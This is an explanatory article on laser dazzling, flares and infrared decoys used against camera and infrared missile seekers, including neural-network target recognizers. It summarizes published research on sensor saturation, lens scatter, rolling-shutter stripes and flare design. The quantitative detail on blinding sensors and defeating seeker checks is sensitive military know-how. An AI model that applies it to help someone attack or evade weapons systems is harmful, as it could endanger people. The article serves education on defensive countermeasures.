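# Laser dazzling and infrared countermeasures against learned electro-optical target recognition

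## Cameras, infrared seekers and the ways they recognize a target

Laser dazzling and infrared countermeasures defend aircraft, ships and vehicles against weapons that find their targets by light or heat. A dazzling laser floods the weapon's camera with light, obscuring part or all of the picture while the beam lasts. A flare is a burning or otherwise hot object that the defender releases to draw a heat-seeking missile away, and an infrared jammer sends a modulated beam into the missile's sensor. All three act on the seeker, the sensor and processing that a missile or drone uses to find its target and steer towards it. For decades engineers wrote the rules that seekers used to separate targets from background. Some designers now use neural networks, which learn their criteria from example images.

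### From the scene to a pixel

Light from the scene enters the seeker through a protective dome and passes an aperture, which limits how much gets in. A lens then focuses it onto a flat array of light-sensitive pixels. The ratio of the lens's focal length f to the aperture's diameter D is the F-number, and a lower F-number puts more light on each pixel. The field of view is θ = 2 arctan(d/2f), where d is the width of the array. A longer focal length spreads a distant target over more pixels but narrows the view. Westlake's doctoral thesis, *The Application of Deep Learning Algorithms to Longwave Infrared Missile Seekers* (2021), funded by the missile maker MBDA, notes that if the view is too narrow, the target fills it too early as the missile closes in, and the seeker loses its lock.

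In an ordinary silicon camera, arriving photons release electrons. Once per frame, each pixel collects these electrons in a small electrical well for a fixed period called the integration time. The camera then converts the charge into a voltage and rounds it to a whole number, which is the brightness value that any later processing receives.

The full-well capacity is the maximum number of electrons a pixel's well can hold. For example, a pixel might hold 10,000 electrons and have a converter with 256 levels, from 0 to 255. It would read 51 with 2,000 electrons and 255 with 10,000. If ten times as much light then arrived, it would still read 255. At this maximum reading, the pixel is in saturation and no longer registers differences in light. A shorter integration time brings a bright scene back within range, but the signal from the dim parts of the scene then falls closer to the noise level.

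Cooled infrared arrays work in much the same way as silicon sensors but use other semiconductors. In most uncooled thermal cameras, incoming radiation slightly warms the pixels, and the camera measures the resulting change in electrical resistance. These pixels have no well of electrons to fill, but the cameras still saturate because the readout can only measure signals up to a limit.

### Visible, mid-wave and long-wave

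A visible-light camera works at wavelengths of roughly 0.4 to 0.7 micrometres (µm) and mostly records reflected light, so it needs the sun or a lamp. A thermal camera records radiation that objects give off themselves, by day or night. Planck's law gives the amount for an ideal emitter:

M = (C₁/λ⁵) · 1/(exp(C₂/λT) − 1)

M is the power that each unit of surface emits per unit of wavelength, λ is the wavelength, T is the absolute temperature, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. Real surfaces emit a fraction of M, called their emissivity. As T rises, emission grows at every wavelength and the peak moves towards shorter wavelengths. The peak lies at about 2,898/T micrometres, with T in kelvin, so metal at 450 °C peaks near 4 µm and a ship's hull at 15 °C peaks near 10 µm.

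The atmosphere narrows the choice of wavelengths further. Water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb much of the infrared, but they leave two useful windows, the mid-wave band at 3–5 µm and the long-wave band at 8–14 µm. The two calculated peaks fall within these windows. Anti-aircraft missiles typically use the mid-wave band, where hot engine parts and exhaust gas stand out. Westlake judges the long-wave band better for ships, whose large surfaces are close to the temperature of their surroundings, though he credits the mid-wave band with better transmission over long ranges and in humid air. Both bands penetrate haze and smoke better than visible light does, but fog droplets scatter them strongly. Rain can cut transmission by as much as 20% per kilometre, and it also wets every surface, which evens out the temperature differences that make up the picture.

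The band matters for countermeasures because a sensor responds to only part of the spectrum. Light is in-band if it falls within the range the sensor is built to detect, and out-of-band otherwise. A carbon dioxide laser at 10.6 µm is in-band for a long-wave thermal camera but out-of-band for a phone camera. An experiment on one of these cameras is therefore weak evidence about the other unless the mechanism is common to both.

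### From reticle seekers to imaging seekers

The first widely used heat-seeking missiles, from the 1950s on, had reticle seekers, which use a single detector behind a patterned mask and do not form an image. In the simplest version, the mask spins and its opaque segments interrupt the light from the hot target. The timing of the interruptions indicates the target's direction. Every hot object in view contributes to the detector's one signal, so the seeker is vulnerable to flares and to jammers that flash in a way that disturbs the timing.

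Later designs swept a very narrow view across the scene in a pattern and assembled something like a picture in memory. Imaging seekers form a picture on a detector array without sweeping, then search it for the target. The AIM-9X, the imaging version of the American Sidewinder missile, has an array of 128 by 128 elements, so it obtains 16,384 brightness values per frame, while earlier versions had one signal. The processing can use size, shape and movement as well as heat, which makes it easier to reject a flare, because a flare is small and falls behind the aircraft. Jamming that relies on timing also loses most of its effect. A jammer can still spoil the picture by shining enough light into the lens, so the defence has moved from disturbing a signal to corrupting an image.

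Ordinary cameras have also long served as seekers. The American AGM-65 Maverick missile, in service since 1972, carried a television camera that the crew pointed at the target, and the missile then steered to keep that part of the picture steady. Cameras and computers able to run a neural network have recently become cheap enough for a small drone. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Military Analyze Russian Drone Equipped with MV Tech* describes a Russian drone that converts an analogue camera's signal for an Orange Pi 5, a single-board computer costing $120 to $150. RBC-Ukraine prices a Ukrainian guidance module, the TFL-1, at $50 to $100 and lists a neural-network mode for armoured targets among its functions.

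The wider accounts come largely from the parties to the war. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says in *Smart weapons*, an undated web page, that more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision are in use. It describes neural networks that detect equipment and personnel, and drones that lock onto a target during the approach and continue after losing their radio link, though a human makes the final decision to attack. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) relays a similar description of long-range drones, which switch from manual guidance to autonomous control for the final approach. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) reported Russian developers' claims that their Tyuvik drones strike autonomously once operators have determined the target, and added that both Russia and Ukraine had difficulties with machine vision.

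These accounts are good evidence that onboard recognition is in service, but weak evidence of how well it works. The ministry says its Avengers Labs platform detects 70% of the enemy equipment in certain video streams, but it names no test conditions, and the figure is for software that analyzes drone footage, not for a seeker on its final approach. An engineer told RBC-Ukraine that reliable performance was "extremely difficult", above all for soldiers on foot seen through simple optics. A neural network on a drone also does not necessarily recognize targets. The one in IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* works out the drone's position by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, such systems typically don't carry out the whole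 process of finding, selecting and engaging a target by themselves.

### Written rules and trained networks

A classical tracker follows hand-written rules. A learned recognizer is a neural network trained on example images to detect, classify or track targets. Both must turn a grid of brightness values into a steering direction, and the intermediate tasks are largely the same.

| Task | Classical tracker | Learned recognizer |
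|---|---|---|
| Find candidates | Compare a window with its surroundings, or apply a brightness threshold | Compute possible boxes for every region of the image |
| Describe them | Measure chosen properties, such as elongation | Compute features whose weights come from training |
| Accept or reject | Apply a limit, a template score or a small classifier | Apply a limit to a confidence score |
| Follow over time | Take the new brightness centre or the best template match | Match learned features, or link boxes between frames |
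| Correct a weakness | Rewrite a rule or move a threshold | Retrain with other examples |

Westlake describes a typical classical chain for ships. A contrast filter slides two concentric rectangles over the image and scores how much the inner one differs from the ring around it. Because the comparison is local, a brightness change across the whole scene has little effect. However, the inner rectangle has to match the target's size, so the filter needs an estimate of the range, which a thermal image doesn't supply. Segmentation then marks the pixels that belong to the candidate, for instance those above a brightness threshold, and yields a silhouette and its centre. The chain reduces the silhouette to a few numbers, such as its elongation and the ratio of its highest to its average brightness, which designers have used to tell ships from flares. A classifier compares these numbers with stored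 examples.

Template matching is simpler. The tracker stores a small picture of the target, or of its outlines, compares it with every position in the new frame and moves to the position with the highest correlation. *Dazzling Evaluation of the Impact of a High-Repetition-Rate CO2 Pulsed Laser* (2024) applied an edge filter and then template matching to images from a real uncooled long-wave infrared camera with 400 by 300 pixels. The laser light added many false edges to the images, which degraded the matching.

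A neural detector consists of layers of small filters, each layer working on the output of the one before, with no separate stage for silhouettes or elongation. To set the filters' weights, a training program runs many thousands of labelled images through the network, measures the error in the output and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Westlake used YOLOv3, a detector that processes the whole image in one pass. It divides the image into cells at three scales, of 8, 16 and 32 pixels a side, and computes three boxes for each cell, which makes 32,256 boxes for a frame of 1,024 by 512 pixels. In Westlake's version, each box came with 19 numbers: four for position and size, one for the confidence that the box holds an object, four for the type of ship and ten for its class.

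Nearly all of those boxes are worthless, and two steps remove them. The program first discards every box with a confidence below 0.5. It then keeps the most confident remaining box, deletes the others that overlap it too much, and repeats this until no duplicates are left. Even the learned chain therefore ends in a hand-written rule, and countermeasure light that only lowers the confidence from 0.55 to 0.45 removes the target from the output.

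A detector processes each frame independently. A program can track a target between frames by linking detection boxes that are close together and look alike. A learned tracker instead takes a crop of the target from an earlier frame and searches the new frame for the region with the most similar learned features. This is also template matching, but it compares the network's features instead of raw brightness or edges.

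The two families are therefore less sharply separated than the table suggests. Westlake considers a small neural network perhaps the most effective classifier in existing ship-recognition systems, where it works on features that people designed. A modern detector learns its features during training, and it is hard to predict from the weights how an unusual bright patch will affect them.

### Measuring success and failure

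Testers score a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes that people or a simulator drew around the true targets. They usually measure agreement by box overlap, also known as intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes score 1 and separate boxes score 0. Westlake counted a detection as correct if the overlap was at least 0.5. This threshold is lenient, because a box of the right size that sits a third of its width to one side still scores exactly 0.5. A flare or a laser spot could therefore pull the box well off the middle of the target, and the detection would still count as correct.

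With correct detections established, the remaining measures are simple ratios:

- Recall = correct detections / targets present
- Precision = correct detections / all detections
- F-score = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall)

Suppose 100 frames show one ship each, and the detector outputs 80 boxes, of which 72 are correct. Recall is 0.72, precision is 0.90 and the F-score is 0.80. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision, so neither figure is very informative without the other.

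Westlake's results depended heavily on the training images. He trained YOLOv3 on images from a synthetic set of 972,000 and tested it on a real long-wave infrared sequence of one frigate in front of a built-up shore. With plain synthetic images, the F-score reached only 0.198 because the network found the ship in just 11% of cases, although its precision was perfect. Varying the seas, skies and background clutter in the training images raised the score to 0.818. Adding 8,343 real visible-light photographs, with their brightness adjusted to resemble the thermal sequence, raised it to 0.945. These are the peak scores during training, selected using the same test sequence, so they probably overstate the network's performance somewhat. The training set also lacked the frigate's class, and the network had no "something else" category, so it most often assigned the ship to a Japanese destroyer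 class.

All these measures count frames, but a missile has to track its target continuously. A detector that misses every tenth frame has a recall of 0.9, and so does one that works for 90 frames and then fails for ten in a row. A seeker using the first detector may well hit its target, while one using the second may fly past. Break-lock is the moment when a tracker stops following its assigned target, even if it then follows a flare steadily and with high confidence.

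### Whether training changes the failure

Westlake expects seekers with neural networks to be "impervious to confusion by soft-kill countermeasures", which deceive a missile instead of destroying it. This is a forecast, as his measurements concern the detection of ships against sea and shore. It is a reasonable one, because a rule that follows the brightest spot will follow a brighter flare, while a network that has learned a ship's outline can also use its shape. Westlake's network also kept detecting the frigate when only part of it remained in the frame, and glare hides part of a ship in a roughly similar way.

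The opposite is about as plausible. Glare adds rings, streaks and edges as well as hiding things, and these may appear in none of the training images. The jump from 0.198 to 0.818 shows how badly a network can do when its training images differ from the real ones. An engineer can at least work out beforehand how a written rule will fail.

When every pixel on the target is saturated, the frame contains no information about the target, and both rule-based recognizers and trained networks can rely only on earlier frames. Any difference in how the two fail under countermeasures must therefore appear in partial cases, where the light has spoiled some of the image or a decoy appears alongside the target. Testing this properly requires running both kinds of recognizer on the same spoiled images, with the same definition of failure.

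## What laser light does to a camera image

A distant laser reaches the seeker as a nearly parallel beam, which the lens focuses to a point, so a weak beam spoils only a few pixels. As the beam gets stronger, the bright area spreads, haze and streaks appear further out, charge leaks between pixels, and eventually the laser permanently damages the sensor. Any effect short of damage counts as dazzle, because the sensor recovers once the light stops.

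### The saturated point

Peng, Gemar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through Flare*, modelled the whole path from scene to pixel value so that they could train a network to repair dazzled images. Their simulation starts with two patterns of light on the sensor. One is the scene, which the lens blurs slightly. The other is the laser, a single point that the lens spreads into a characteristic pattern, the point spread function. The two patterns add up, and a certain share of the arriving photons, the quantum efficiency, releases electrons. The rest of the chain fits on one line:

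s = min(s_sat, ⌊G · min(e_sat, e + n) + n_q⌋)

Here s is the final pixel value, e is the number of electrons released by light, n is the number added by the sensor's own noise, and e_sat is the full-well capacity. G is the gain, n_q is a small rounding error, s_sat is the converter's highest output, and the half-brackets mean rounding down.

In the formula, either the pixel's well capacity or the converter's maximum value can clip the signal. Peng and colleagues use a well of 25,500 electrons, a gain of 0.37 and a 16-bit converter. A full well then produces a value of only about 9,400, far below the converter's maximum of 65,535. A program that identified saturated pixels by searching for that maximum would find none, even in the middle of a laser spot.

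Irradiance is the power of the light falling on each unit of area. The irradiance that just fills a pixel's well is

I_sat = e_sat · hc / (λ · t · Δx² · Q_e)

where h is Planck's constant, c is the speed of light, λ is the wavelength, t is the integration time, Δx is the width of a pixel and Q_e is the quantum efficiency. The term hc/λ is the energy of one photon. Peng and colleagues' sensor has a quantum efficiency of 0.56, so it needs about 45,500 photons to release 25,500 electrons. At 532 nanometres (nm), the green of a common laser pointer, these photons carry 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules. Dividing by the area of a pixel 2.9 µm wide and by an integration time of 0.1 seconds gives an I_sat of about 0.02 watts per square metre.

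This is the irradiance at the sensor, behind the lens, and it is roughly a fifty-thousandth of full sunlight. The beam outside can be far weaker because the lens gathers light over its whole aperture and concentrates it on a spot a few micrometres across. *Laser Safety Calculations for Imaging Sensors* (Ritt, 2019) gives a formula for the peak irradiance of this spot. For the lens simulated by Peng and colleagues, with an aperture of 11 mm and a focal length of 110 mm, the formula gives a peak more than two million times as intense as the beam arriving at the lens, if the glass absorbs nothing.

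Ritt uses the same saturation formula but points out that the scene already fills part of the well. Automatic exposure usually aims for an average pixel value of about half the maximum, so the laser only has to supply the other half. Integration time matters more, because cutting it from 0.1 seconds to 1 millisecond raises I_sat a hundredfold. It also makes the scene a hundred times darker in the image. For out-of-band light, Q_e is close to zero, so I_sat is very large. The formula doesn't apply to uncooled thermal cameras, because their pixels have no wells.

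### Why the spot spreads

Even with a perfect lens, light spreads slightly as it passes through a round aperture. This diffraction turns a point of light into a small disk with faint rings around it, called the Airy pattern. The disk has a radius of 1.22 λF, where λ is the wavelength and F is the F-number. For a blue 488 nm laser and one of Ritt's cameras, which had an F-number of 1.8, the radius is 1.1 µm, less than the width of one pixel. But the bright spot Ritt measured on this camera had a radius of 475 pixels, or 1.6 mm.

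Much of the difference comes from clipping. If the centre of the pattern receives a million times I_sat, any part with more than a millionth of the central irradiance also saturates, so the faint outskirts appear as white as the centre.

The size of the white area follows from how quickly the pattern fades. Averaged over the rings, the irradiance of the Airy pattern falls with the cube of the distance r from the centre. The edge of the white area lies where it has fallen to I_sat, so r³ is proportional to the laser's power. This gives the cube-root law for the spot's diameter:

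x_sat ∝ (I₀/I_sat)^(1/3)

where I₀ is the irradiance of the laser. At 1,000 times saturation, the spot is about ten times as wide as at the reference level, and at a million times it is about 100 times as wide. The law gives only ratios, so somebody has to measure the spot at one level first. It also means that halving the width of a spot requires removing seven-eighths of the laser light.

The law began as an empirical finding on infrared cameras. Schleijpen and colleagues (2007), in *Laser dazzling of focal plane array cameras*, directed mid-wave infrared lasers at detector arrays and explained the size of the saturated area by the point spread function of the optics. Benoist and Schleijpen (2014), in *Modeling of the over-exposed pixel area of CCD cameras*, found the same cube-root law in visible-light cameras under a continuous 532 nm laser at fairly low irradiance. At higher irradiance,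 the spot grew faster than predicted.

More recent measurements in *Fresnel Diffraction Model for Laser Dazzling Spots* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also support the cube-root law. Wang and colleagues counted saturated pixels in two cameras under a 532 nm laser. If the width of the saturated spot grows with the cube root of the laser power, its area should grow with the power raised to 2/3, or about 0.67. The measured exponents were 0.66 for a sensor with its wiring behind the light-sensitive layer and 0.73 for one with its wiring in front, possibly because the wires in front scatter light, as Wang and colleagues suspect. None of the three experiments used an uncooled long-wave camera, so the law is inferred for those cameras from the shared optics rather than measured directly.

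### Scatter and lens flare

Diffraction explains the size of small spots well but not that of large ones, because the lens also scatters light. Every glass surface is slightly rough and scatters a little light, and a camera lens with seven elements can have fourteen surfaces. Ritt measured this scatter in seven commercial lenses. The scattered light faded with about the 2.5th power of the angle, more slowly than the diffraction rings, so it exceeds the diffracted light beyond a certain distance from the centre. If the edge of a spot lies in that outer region, the spot's width grows roughly as the laser power to the 0.4, instead of the 0.33 expected from diffraction.

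The table below shows a selection of Ritt's results for the camera with the blue laser. It gives the spot's measured radius in pixels, along with the radius calculated from diffraction alone, from scatter alone and from both. Light levels are relative to the first row.

| Relative light | Diffraction | Scatter | Both | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 10 | 18 |
| 14 | 23 | 0 | 27 | 29 |
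| 160 | 51 | 72 | 82 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 164 | 176 | 153 |
| 7,600 | 185 | 372 | 389 | 475 |

In the last row, the spot spans about 65% of the image's width, and diffraction accounts for well under half of its radius. Across the first thousandfold increase, the measured radius grows from 18 to 153 pixels, a factor of 8.5. This is close to the factor of ten given by the cube-root law, but the agreement is partly accidental. The 18-pixel spot was nearly twice its calculated size, probably because of imperfect focusing, which Ritt leaves out of his equations, and scatter had already enlarged the 153-pixel spot. The cube-root law is therefore good for estimating the order of magnitude, but a tester who needs the outline of a spot in a particular camera has to measure it.

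Scatter faded at a similar rate in all seven lenses, but its strength near the centre varied about ninetyfold. According to *Estimation of Lens Stray Light*, the real pattern on a sensor is "rarely comparable to a simple Airy diffraction pattern" in shape or size. Two seekers with the same sensor, focal length and F-number could therefore lose different parts of the picture to the same laser.

Lens flare includes both scatter from clean glass and ghosts, which are secondary spots that form elsewhere on the sensor when light bounces back and forth between the lens elements. Peng and colleagues also simulate the effects of dirt, scratches, grease and smudges, which add halos, streaks, haze and colour bleeding to the image. Ritt's equations omit these effects and the ghosts. A seeker's dome collects dust, salt and rain, so flare is likely to be worse in the field than in a laboratory with a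 clean lens. Flare also depends on the direction of the light. In *Visible and near-infrared laser dazzling of CCD and CMOS cameras*, Santos and colleagues (2018) varied the angle of incidence, wavelength and irradiance, and included wide-angle lenses of the kind found on very small drones.

### Crosstalk between pixels

The model of Peng and colleagues discards electrons that don't fit into a pixel's well. In a real sensor, some of them spill into neighbouring pixels, which then register more light than reached them. The shape of this crosstalk depends on how the sensor moves charge.

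A charge-coupled device (CCD) shifts the charge of all its pixels along the columns to a common readout. An overfull pixel can spill charge along the same path, which draws a bright line through the laser spot from one edge of the picture to the other. Such lines are less common in complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor (CMOS) sensors, now the usual type, because each pixel has its own amplifier. In *Analysis of lattice spots dazzling to CCD irradiated by CW laser*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2017) observed first a saturated point and then a line in a CCD. They also saw a regular grid of extra spots, which they attributed to the chip's fine structure. The effects at 532 nm differed from those at 1,064 nm, an invisible near-infrared wavelength that silicon still detects weakly.

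One sensor in Wang and colleagues' experiment showed what they call oversaturation, in which the brightest part of the laser spot can come out dark. They think it may come from correlated double sampling, in which the camera reads each pixel just after emptying it and again after the exposure, then outputs the difference. If the light is so strong that the pixel is already full at the first reading, the difference is small. Wang and colleagues counted these dark pixels as saturated, but a seeker's software has only the pixel values, in which the spot would be a ring instead of a disk.

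### From dazzle to damage

Peng and colleagues put the damage threshold of silicon sensors at typically six to nine orders of magnitude above the saturation threshold, so a beam typically has to be at least a million times stronger to damage the sensor than to saturate one pixel. Ritt, one of their sources, gives figures that are even further apart. He lists damage to one monochrome CMOS sensor at tens of kilowatts per square centimetre of focal plane and calculates saturation for a camera with the same sensor at about one microwatt per square centimetre, a difference of more than ten orders of magnitude.

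The integration time could account for much of the discrepancy. Ritt's calculation assumes 8.3 milliseconds. With a thousandth of that, I_sat would be a thousand times higher and the gap three orders of magnitude smaller, although the silicon's damage threshold would be the same. The range of six to nine orders of magnitude is best read as a rule of thumb for ordinary settings. It is much more certain that saturation comes before damage, since Ritt calculates that the reverse could happen only with an integration time shorter than 0.1 picoseconds.

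A laser can usually turn the whole image white without damaging the sensor. Wang and colleagues did this with both of their cameras and saw no sign of damage.

Permanent damage also varies in severity. Wallace's *Laser-induced damage threshold is measured for CMOS, CCD, and digital-micromirror devices* summarizes tests in which damaged areas tended to be star-shaped in CMOS images and sometimes stretched vertically in CCD images. Schwarz, Ritt and Eberle compared the output of CMOS cameras with microscope views of their sensors after very short laser pulses. Faults appeared in the output at about a tenth of the energy needed to visibly change the sensor's surface, so a sensor that looks undamaged under a microscope can still produce a faulty image.

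Wallace reports that CMOS cameras tended to be tougher than CCDs, but the values Ritt lists for continuous light don't support this as a general rule. The monochrome CCD withstood more than the monochrome CMOS sensor, while the colour CCD was the weakest of all. In *Visible-band nanosecond pulsed laser damage thresholds of silicon 2D imaging array*, Westgate and James (2022) found that nanosecond pulses began to damage a CCD and two types of CMOS sensor at about the same energy. Disabling the sensors completely took more energy, and the CCDs failed at lower energies than the CMOS sensors.

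### Stripes from row-by-row readout

So far, the laser has been steady and the sensor has exposed all its pixels at once. Most CMOS cameras instead have a rolling shutter, which exposes each row slightly later than the row above. If the laser flickers, some rows collect its light and others don't, so the picture shows horizontal stripes.

The width of a stripe depends on how long each row is exposed and how quickly the camera moves from one row to the next. If each row is exposed for 1 millisecond and the camera reads a new row every 30 microseconds, about 33 rows are collecting light at any moment, and a very brief flash brightens all of them. Making the flash even shorter doesn't narrow the stripe. A longer exposure widens it, so the same flickering source would produce wider stripes at dusk, when exposures are longer, than in sunshine.

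*Invisible CMOS Camera Dazzling for Conducting Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared a simulation of this mechanism with images from a laptop camera and found a structural similarity of 93%. The simulation assumes that each affected row is equally bright from left to right. This is reasonable if lens flare spreads the laser light over the whole sensor, but a weaker beam would leave only a spot cut into slices. The stripes move from frame to frame because the source and the camera aren't synchronized.

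In *They See Me Rollin'*, Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021) tested the effect on seven CMOS cameras, including cheap home cameras, a surveillance model and a phone. They also tested a CCD camera with a global shutter, which exposes all rows at once, for comparison. A global shutter can't produce these stripes, because a flash either falls within the common exposure or misses it. Both works used the stripes to mislead neural networks, but the optical effect doesn't depend on the software that receives the picture.

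### Colours and pulses

In most colour cameras, each pixel has a red, green or blue filter. A laser emits almost a single wavelength, so one group of pixels saturates well before the others. Köhler and colleagues note that such sensors are most sensitive near 530 nm, which makes green lasers the most effective. A moderate red beam might leave the blue channel usable, at least away from the centre of the spot. As the beam gets stronger, enough light leaks through the other filters to saturate those pixels too, and the spot turns from coloured to white. A monochrome or thermal camera has only one channel, so it has no other to use when that one saturates. Peng and colleagues considered three colour channels too coarse to represent a laser, so they simulated 31 wavelengths and converted the result to red, green and blue at the end.

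With pulsed lasers, saturation depends on the energy that arrives during one integration time, so a rapid series of weak pulses fills the pixel wells just as a steady beam of the same average power does. If the pulses are further apart than the frames, a camera with a global shutter produces spoiled frames with clean ones between them. The equivalence with a steady beam does not hold for intense pulses. Schleijpen and colleagues found that the saturated area grew as expected from the optics with weak pulses, but that short, high-energy pulses caused a strongly non-linear response in the detector itself. Pulses also cause damage differently, because a nanosecond pulse delivers its energy before much heat can escape, whereas a steady beam heats the sensor while the material conducts some of the heat away. Researchers therefore state pulsed damage thresholds as energy per area and continuous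 ones as power per area.

### Heated windows

In all the cases so far, the light has to reach the sensor, and the image clears when the light stops. Thermal cameras are also vulnerable to laser beams that their sensors can't detect. The camera's dome or window may absorb such a beam, warm up, and emit infrared radiation of its own.

By Planck's law, heating a surface from 20 °C to 70 °C roughly doubles its emission at 10 µm and increases it about sixfold at 4 µm. The window sits close to the lens and far out of focus, so its radiation spreads over the picture as a smooth fog instead of a spot. After the laser stops, the fog fades only as the window cools. A window emits at a given wavelength only to the extent that it absorbs there, so a perfectly clear one wouldn't fog the image at any temperature. Real windows absorb a little, and some materials, such as germanium, become less transparent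 as they warm. Uneven heating also bends light and blurs the picture. The fog doesn't appear in visible-light cameras, because glass at 70 °C emits practically nothing in the visible range.

### Destroyed and masked information

How well a tracker or neural network still works depends on whether the laser light has saturated the pixels or only added to their signal. Suppose a sensor's pixels can each hold 25,500 electrons, as in Peng and colleagues, and that the background releases 1,000 electrons per pixel and the target 1,200. Because photons arrive at random, the background count typically varies by its square root, or about 32 electrons. The 200-electron difference between target and background is about six times as large, so the target is easy to see.

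If lens flare adds 9,000 electrons to every pixel, the target still exceeds the background by 200 electrons, but its contrast drops from 20% to 2%. Software can restore the contrast by subtracting the added signal, but it can't remove the randomness that came with the extra light. The random variation in each pixel is now about 100 electrons, half the difference between target and background. A target that covers 100 pixels remains easy to detect because averaging over them reduces the variation tenfold, but one that covers a single pixel may go undetected.

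With a veil of 24,500 electrons, the background and the target both fill the well, so the frame no longer records the difference between them. A restoration network can fill the white area with plausible content, but it derives that content from the surroundings and its training images. If a ship lies entirely within the clipped area, the network has no information that favors drawing a ship there over open sea.

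The camera's reaction to glare can make masked information unusable. Suppose automatic exposure cuts the integration time to a hundredth of its previous value. The wells no longer overflow, but the target now releases 12 electrons and the background 10. This difference of 2 electrons is well below the readout noise of 10.5 electrons in Peng and colleagues' sensor, so the target almost disappears.

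Moving stripes clip different rows in successive frames, so a program that combines several frames may recover most of the scene if little has moved in between. This does not work against a steady spot, which stays on the target in every frame if the beam comes from the target itself.

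## Flares, decoys and directed infrared jamming

The glare from a laser mounted on an aircraft appears at the aircraft's own position. A flare leaves the aircraft and gives the seeker a second hot object to follow, while an infrared jammer can make the aircraft appear to be somewhere else. How well each works depends mostly on how the seeker calculates a direction from the heat it detects.

### What a flare has to do

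White (2012), in *Aircraft Infrared Principles, Signatures, Threats, and Countermeasures*, an introductory text from the US Navy, gives four conditions that a flare must meet to draw off a simple heat-seeking missile:

- It must be brighter than the aircraft at the wavelengths the seeker detects.
- It must reach that brightness while it is still close to the aircraft.
- It must burn until the aircraft is out of the seeker's view, because most heat-seeking missiles can't search for a lost target in flight.
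- It must not move away faster than the seeker can turn to follow it.

A simple seeker can't tell two hot objects apart, so it steers towards a point between them, closer to the brighter one. As the flare falls behind, this point moves with it, and the aircraft drifts out of the seeker's view.

Flares are hard to make bright enough because they have to be small. The most common US Navy decoy is a cylinder about 15 cm long and 3.6 cm across, so it can outshine the far larger engine parts only by being much hotter. By Planck's law, a surface at 2,000 °C emits about 37 times as much at 4 µm as metal at 450 °C, so a flare no bigger than its cartridge would match about 0.2 square metres of that metal. The trail of glowing carbon particles behind a burning flare adds to its area. Conventional flares burn magnesium with Teflon, a reaction that needs no oxygen from the air, so altitude and airspeed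 have little effect on the temperature.

A hot flare's advantage shrinks at longer wavelengths. The same 2,000 °C surface emits more than 900 times as much as the metal at 2 µm, but only about seven times at 10 µm. Missile designers moved to longer wavelengths as better detectors became available, mainly to see aircraft from further away and from all sides. According to White, this also made it harder for flares and jammers to outshine the aircraft.

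Rise time is the time a flare takes to reach full brightness. The airstream slows the flare sharply as soon as it leaves the aircraft, so a flare that brightens too late may already be outside the seeker's view.

The apparent separation also depends on the missile's distance. Seen from the side, a gap of 50 m spans slightly less than 1° at 3 km and almost 5° at 600 m. At 3 km, the flare and the aircraft may both still fit easily in the seeker's field of view. White therefore warns that a decoy that fails at one distance may save the aircraft at another.

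### How seekers check for flares

Each of these properties also distinguishes a flare from an aircraft, and later seekers test for the differences.

The colour check compares emission in two wavelength bands. A surface at 2,000 °C emits about five times as much at 2 µm as at 4 µm, whereas metal at 450 °C emits only about a fifth as much at 2 µm as at 4 µm. Size and distance affect both bands equally, so the ratio depends mainly on temperature, and making a flare bigger does not disguise it. A seeker can measure the ratio with two filtered detectors, or with a single detector behind a mask whose segments pass different bands.

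Flare designers have responded to the colour check and the other checks. The table is based on White and an article by Proietti in Emsopedia, an online encyclopedia of electronic warfare.

| Check | What gives an ordinary flare away | Reply | Cost of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Too much short-wave radiation | Cooler materials, some of which ignite in air | Usually less intense, and air-burning materials vary with altitude and speed |
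| Rise time | Sudden jump in brightness | Slower rise | The flare may be too far away once it is bright |
| Motion | Slows and drops behind | Fins or a small thruster | More complex, in a very small package |
| Size and shape | Small compact source | Larger burning area | Needs more material or lower intensity |

The demands on a flare's rise time conflict. Proietti says that a flare must brighten as early as possible, but some seekers reject a flare that brightens unrealistically fast. White considers rise time too weak a criterion on its own, which makes sense because an aircraft also brightens suddenly when it lights its afterburner. A seeker can still use rise time to trigger its other checks.

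White is confident that designers can always make a decoy to defeat a missile whose workings they know, but the crew doesn't know which missile is approaching. A heat-seeking missile emits no radar signal that would identify it, and when White was writing, no system in service could determine its type. Aircraft therefore release several kinds of flare together or in succession, so that at least one might pass the missile's checks. Carrying several kinds takes up space and adds weight, and neither White nor Proietti gives success rates that would show how much it helps.

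A crew can release flares continuously while crossing a dangerous area, so that a missile never gets a stable lock. White calls this highly effective against all heat-seeking missiles, but it requires a very large number of flares. Waiting for a launch warning saves flares, but it is less effective and depends on the warning system detecting the launch.

### Decoys and smoke at sea

Ships use decoys in a similar way, and the decoy's task depends on whether the missile has locked on. In distraction, the ship launches decoys before the seeker has acquired the ship, so that the seeker finds a decoy first. In seduction, the seeker is already following the ship, and a decoy must appear in the same view, outshine the ship and then draw the seeker away. Proietti adds dilution, in which many decoys resembling the ship burn at once. With three perfect copies and a missile that picks at random, the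 ship would have a one-in-four chance of being targeted.

A distraction decoy can burn well away from the ship because the missile has not yet locked on, but a seduction decoy has to start close to the ship to draw the lock away. Westlake describes phosphorus-based decoys that burn for 30 to 60 seconds and produce an infrared cloud about as large as the ship. A ship travelling at 30 knots covers only about 460 to 930 m in that time, so crews use a "walk-off", launching successive decoys further and further from the ship. Ideally, the missile locks onto each new cloud in turn until the ship is outside the missile's field of view.

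The size of the cloud matters against imaging seekers, which can easily tell a small point of heat from a ship. But even a large round cloud doesn't have a ship's outline, and designers of anti-ship seekers have used properties such as elongation and evenness of brightness to separate the two.

Westlake cites estimates that infrared decoys defeated well over 90% of anti-ship missiles until the mid-1990s, but only 35–58% after seekers gained checks against decoys. These figures combine different missiles, ships and situations, so they are better evidence of a decline in decoy effectiveness than of a particular ship's chance of survival.

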